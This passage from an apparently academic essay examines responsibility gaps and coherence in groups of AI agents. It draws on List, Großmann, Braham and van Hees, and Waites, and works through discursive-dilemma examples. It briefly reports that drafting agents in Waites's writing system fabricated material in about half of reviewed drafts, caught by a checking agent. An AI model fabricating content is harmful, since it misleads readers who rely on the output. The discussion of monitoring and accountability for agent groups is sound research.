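In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) treats such cases as instances of a problem that corporations and AI systems share. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List calls this shortfall a *responsibility gap*. It arises when an organisation or machine does something for which we would hold a person responsible, but no person is fully responsible and we don't treat the organisation or machine as able to bear responsibility.

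In List's view, people can be responsible for a group's action only if they carried it out knowingly and willingly, authorised it, or designed the organisation that produced it. People can be responsible for what an AI system does through the same roles. In the release case, the manager who approved the premise-based procedure and the engineer who chose it could each be responsible if they should have known that it could overrule every agent. If both took reasonable care, there may be some responsibility that no person bears.

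According to List, the group or machine itself can bear the leftover share of responsibility only if it meets three conditions. It must be able to make moral judgments about its options and respond to them, have access to the information those judgments need, and have control over what it chooses. He thinks some corporations meet these conditions and that AI systems could in principle. He describes group agents as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on "social" hardware, made of people instead of circuits. He therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system can bear responsibility or its legal representatives take on all of it. If neither the system nor anyone at fault can answer for a harm, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays even without being at fault.

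The company's panel would fail the first of these conditions. Its agents can discuss whether a release is right, but the program that combines their votes cannot respond to the objection that all of them oppose it. List notes that well-run corporations have compliance departments and ethics committees for this purpose. A panel of AI agents could have a modest equivalent in which the program checks, before acting, whether any agent agrees with the decision. If none does, the program stops and asks a named person. Someone at the company would then have to decide whether to overrule the agents.

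*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, criticizes both halves of his proposal. Nobody knows how to build a machine that qualifies as a moral agent, and a medical system that diagnoses better than doctors should not have to wait until someone does, since regulators can test it and withdraw it. Strict liability makes people pay in full for harms for which, by assumption, they are not fully to blame. The reply suggests no-fault insurance, at least in medicine, so that victims are compensated without anyone having to take blame they don't deserve.

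The reply also questions the comparison with corporations. Members make up a corporation, and some have agreed to answer for it. Programmers and users don't make up an AI system, and they may lose track of how an adaptive system changes once it is on the market. List accepts the first difference but does not think it defeats his view. Groups of AI agents complicate the comparison further. They have members, as corporations do, but those members are AI systems, so holding them to account raises the same difficulty.

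For a panel that works for one company, the gap seems manageable, because the company chose the rule and ordinary corporate liability already covers its products. It is harder to manage when the agents belong to different principals and no one designed the group. The earthquake agents could follow a procedure that none of the four organisations approved and agree on a delivery plan that all four would have rejected. Insurance could compensate the people harmed, but it would not identify anyone with the duty to correct the procedure.

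A theorem suggests that careless design is not the only cause of this. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a result by Braham and van Hees on group decisions like the discursive dilemma: any procedure that leaves no responsibility gap and avoids what they call fragmentation must be a dictatorship. Fragmentation means roughly that different people answer for different parts of a decision and nobody answers for the whole. A company that wants one clear answer to "who decided this?" will be drawn to a single lead agent, and would lose information by relying on one. It would still have to name the person who answers for that agent.

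*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) classes the moral agency of non-human collectives as contested, with List on one side and Hakli and Mäkelä on the other. Hakli and Mäkelä deny that either robots or collectives can be morally responsible.

### Does collective alignment only move the problem?

Großmann argues that alignment does not "compose", meaning that aligned parts need not form an aligned whole. If developers respond by aligning the group, the same problem arises when it interacts with other groups, people and institutions. Developers would have to establish alignment again at each level.

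The main empirical evidence for this is weaker than the claim. Großmann cites Shen and colleagues' study of AI organisations and the conformity experiments of De Marzo and colleagues, but concedes that neither established that the individual agents were aligned. The release example fills this gap because its agents are aligned by definition and their majorities still conflict. The same problem can recur among groups. Suppose three companies each have a panel with a consistent record and must decide together whether a shared component is fit for use. If the three panels' records match the judgments of A, B and C respectively, majorities of the panels will contradict each other just as majorities of the agents did.

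The opposite view starts from human institutions, which have never relied on perfect members. In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) argues that groups of AI agents can become reliable the way audited companies and peer-reviewed journals do, by separating duties and restricting access to information. Waites built a document-writing system in which one agent drafts text that must satisfy two reviewers. The first reviewer checks every claim against the sources, and the second judges the argument without access to them.

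Over 474 tasks, the checking agent classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as containing fabrications. The system completed 69% of the tasks, taking 4.3 rounds on average, and its quality scores rose by 79% between first and final drafts. Given a task it could complete only by inventing material, the system moved over five rounds from fabricating to declining and proposing alternatives, although no agent was instructed to do this.

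As Waites acknowledges, these figures come from a working system, not a controlled experiment. All the agents ran on one family of models, there was no comparison with a single agent given the same budget, and the system itself wrote the paper under human direction. The figures are a reason to run a controlled experiment, but they are not yet much evidence of how large the benefit is.

Even a large benefit from the writing system would not refute Großmann, who addresses a different question. The system started with a clear standard, that sources should support the claims and the argument should be good, and its structure helped unreliable agents meet it. A group with one principal is in the same position. When principals disagree about the standard, dividing the work among drafters and reviewers will not settle whose standard the reviewers apply.

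But moving a problem can also make it easier. A company can hardly inspect everything a language model might do, but it can use a short program to run its procedure on every possible profile for two or three conditions, and change the procedure if it dislikes a result. This works only while the agenda is fixed and the rule is explicit. Großmann's pessimism is more justified for open-ended groups, where agents join and leave and nobody has written down how their outputs combine. For those groups, Großmann recommends monitoring them continuously instead of certifying them once, and keeping the people who deploy agents identifiable and accountable.

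### Must a group without a common goal be coherent?

This may seem to ask too much of some groups. We expect consistency from a person because a person has one set of aims and beliefs, and contradictions make those aims harder to achieve, but three households have three sets. If nobody holds the group's goals, it is unclear who suffers when its decisions conflict. Kornhauser and Sager's three friends, for example, could go to the bistro without owing anyone a consistent set of reasons.

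Theorists of group agency accept part of this. Pettit (2023) holds in *Five elements of group agency* that a group agent needs people who combine to pursue shared goals across varied situations. List denies that villagers who cooperate to provide some public good, or workers who strike together, thereby form a group agent. Pettit's earlier argument that groups must impose reason at the collective level applied to groups that avow purposes, and agents that meet once to report what their households would like may not avow any.

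But the objection fails when the group's decisions have joint consequences. Suppose the households' agents vote on three claims: the building should order new windows, ordering them would require a loan, and the building should take out a loan.

| | Order windows? | Would ordering require a loan? | Take out a loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
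| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Agent 2 believes that the reserve fund will cover the cost. Each agent is consistent, but together they order windows, accept that they cannot pay for them without a loan, and refuse the loan. If the fund is too small, the glazier goes unpaid and can sue. All three households then share the legal costs, and each might have preferred either ordering with a loan or not ordering at all. The households can all regret this result without sharing a goal, because it is bad by each household's own standards. The glazier also has a claim on the building that does not depend on what its residents want.

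Such a group therefore needs consistency among the decisions that people or programs will act on together, but can often do without it elsewhere. The households need not agree on why they want windows or how much quiet is worth. A simple procedure is enough to avoid the lawsuit. An accountant first settles whether the fund is large enough, and the agents then vote only on the windows and the loan. If the fund is too small to order the windows without a loan, every consistent agent that votes for the windows also votes for the loan, so if the windows win a majority, the loan does too.
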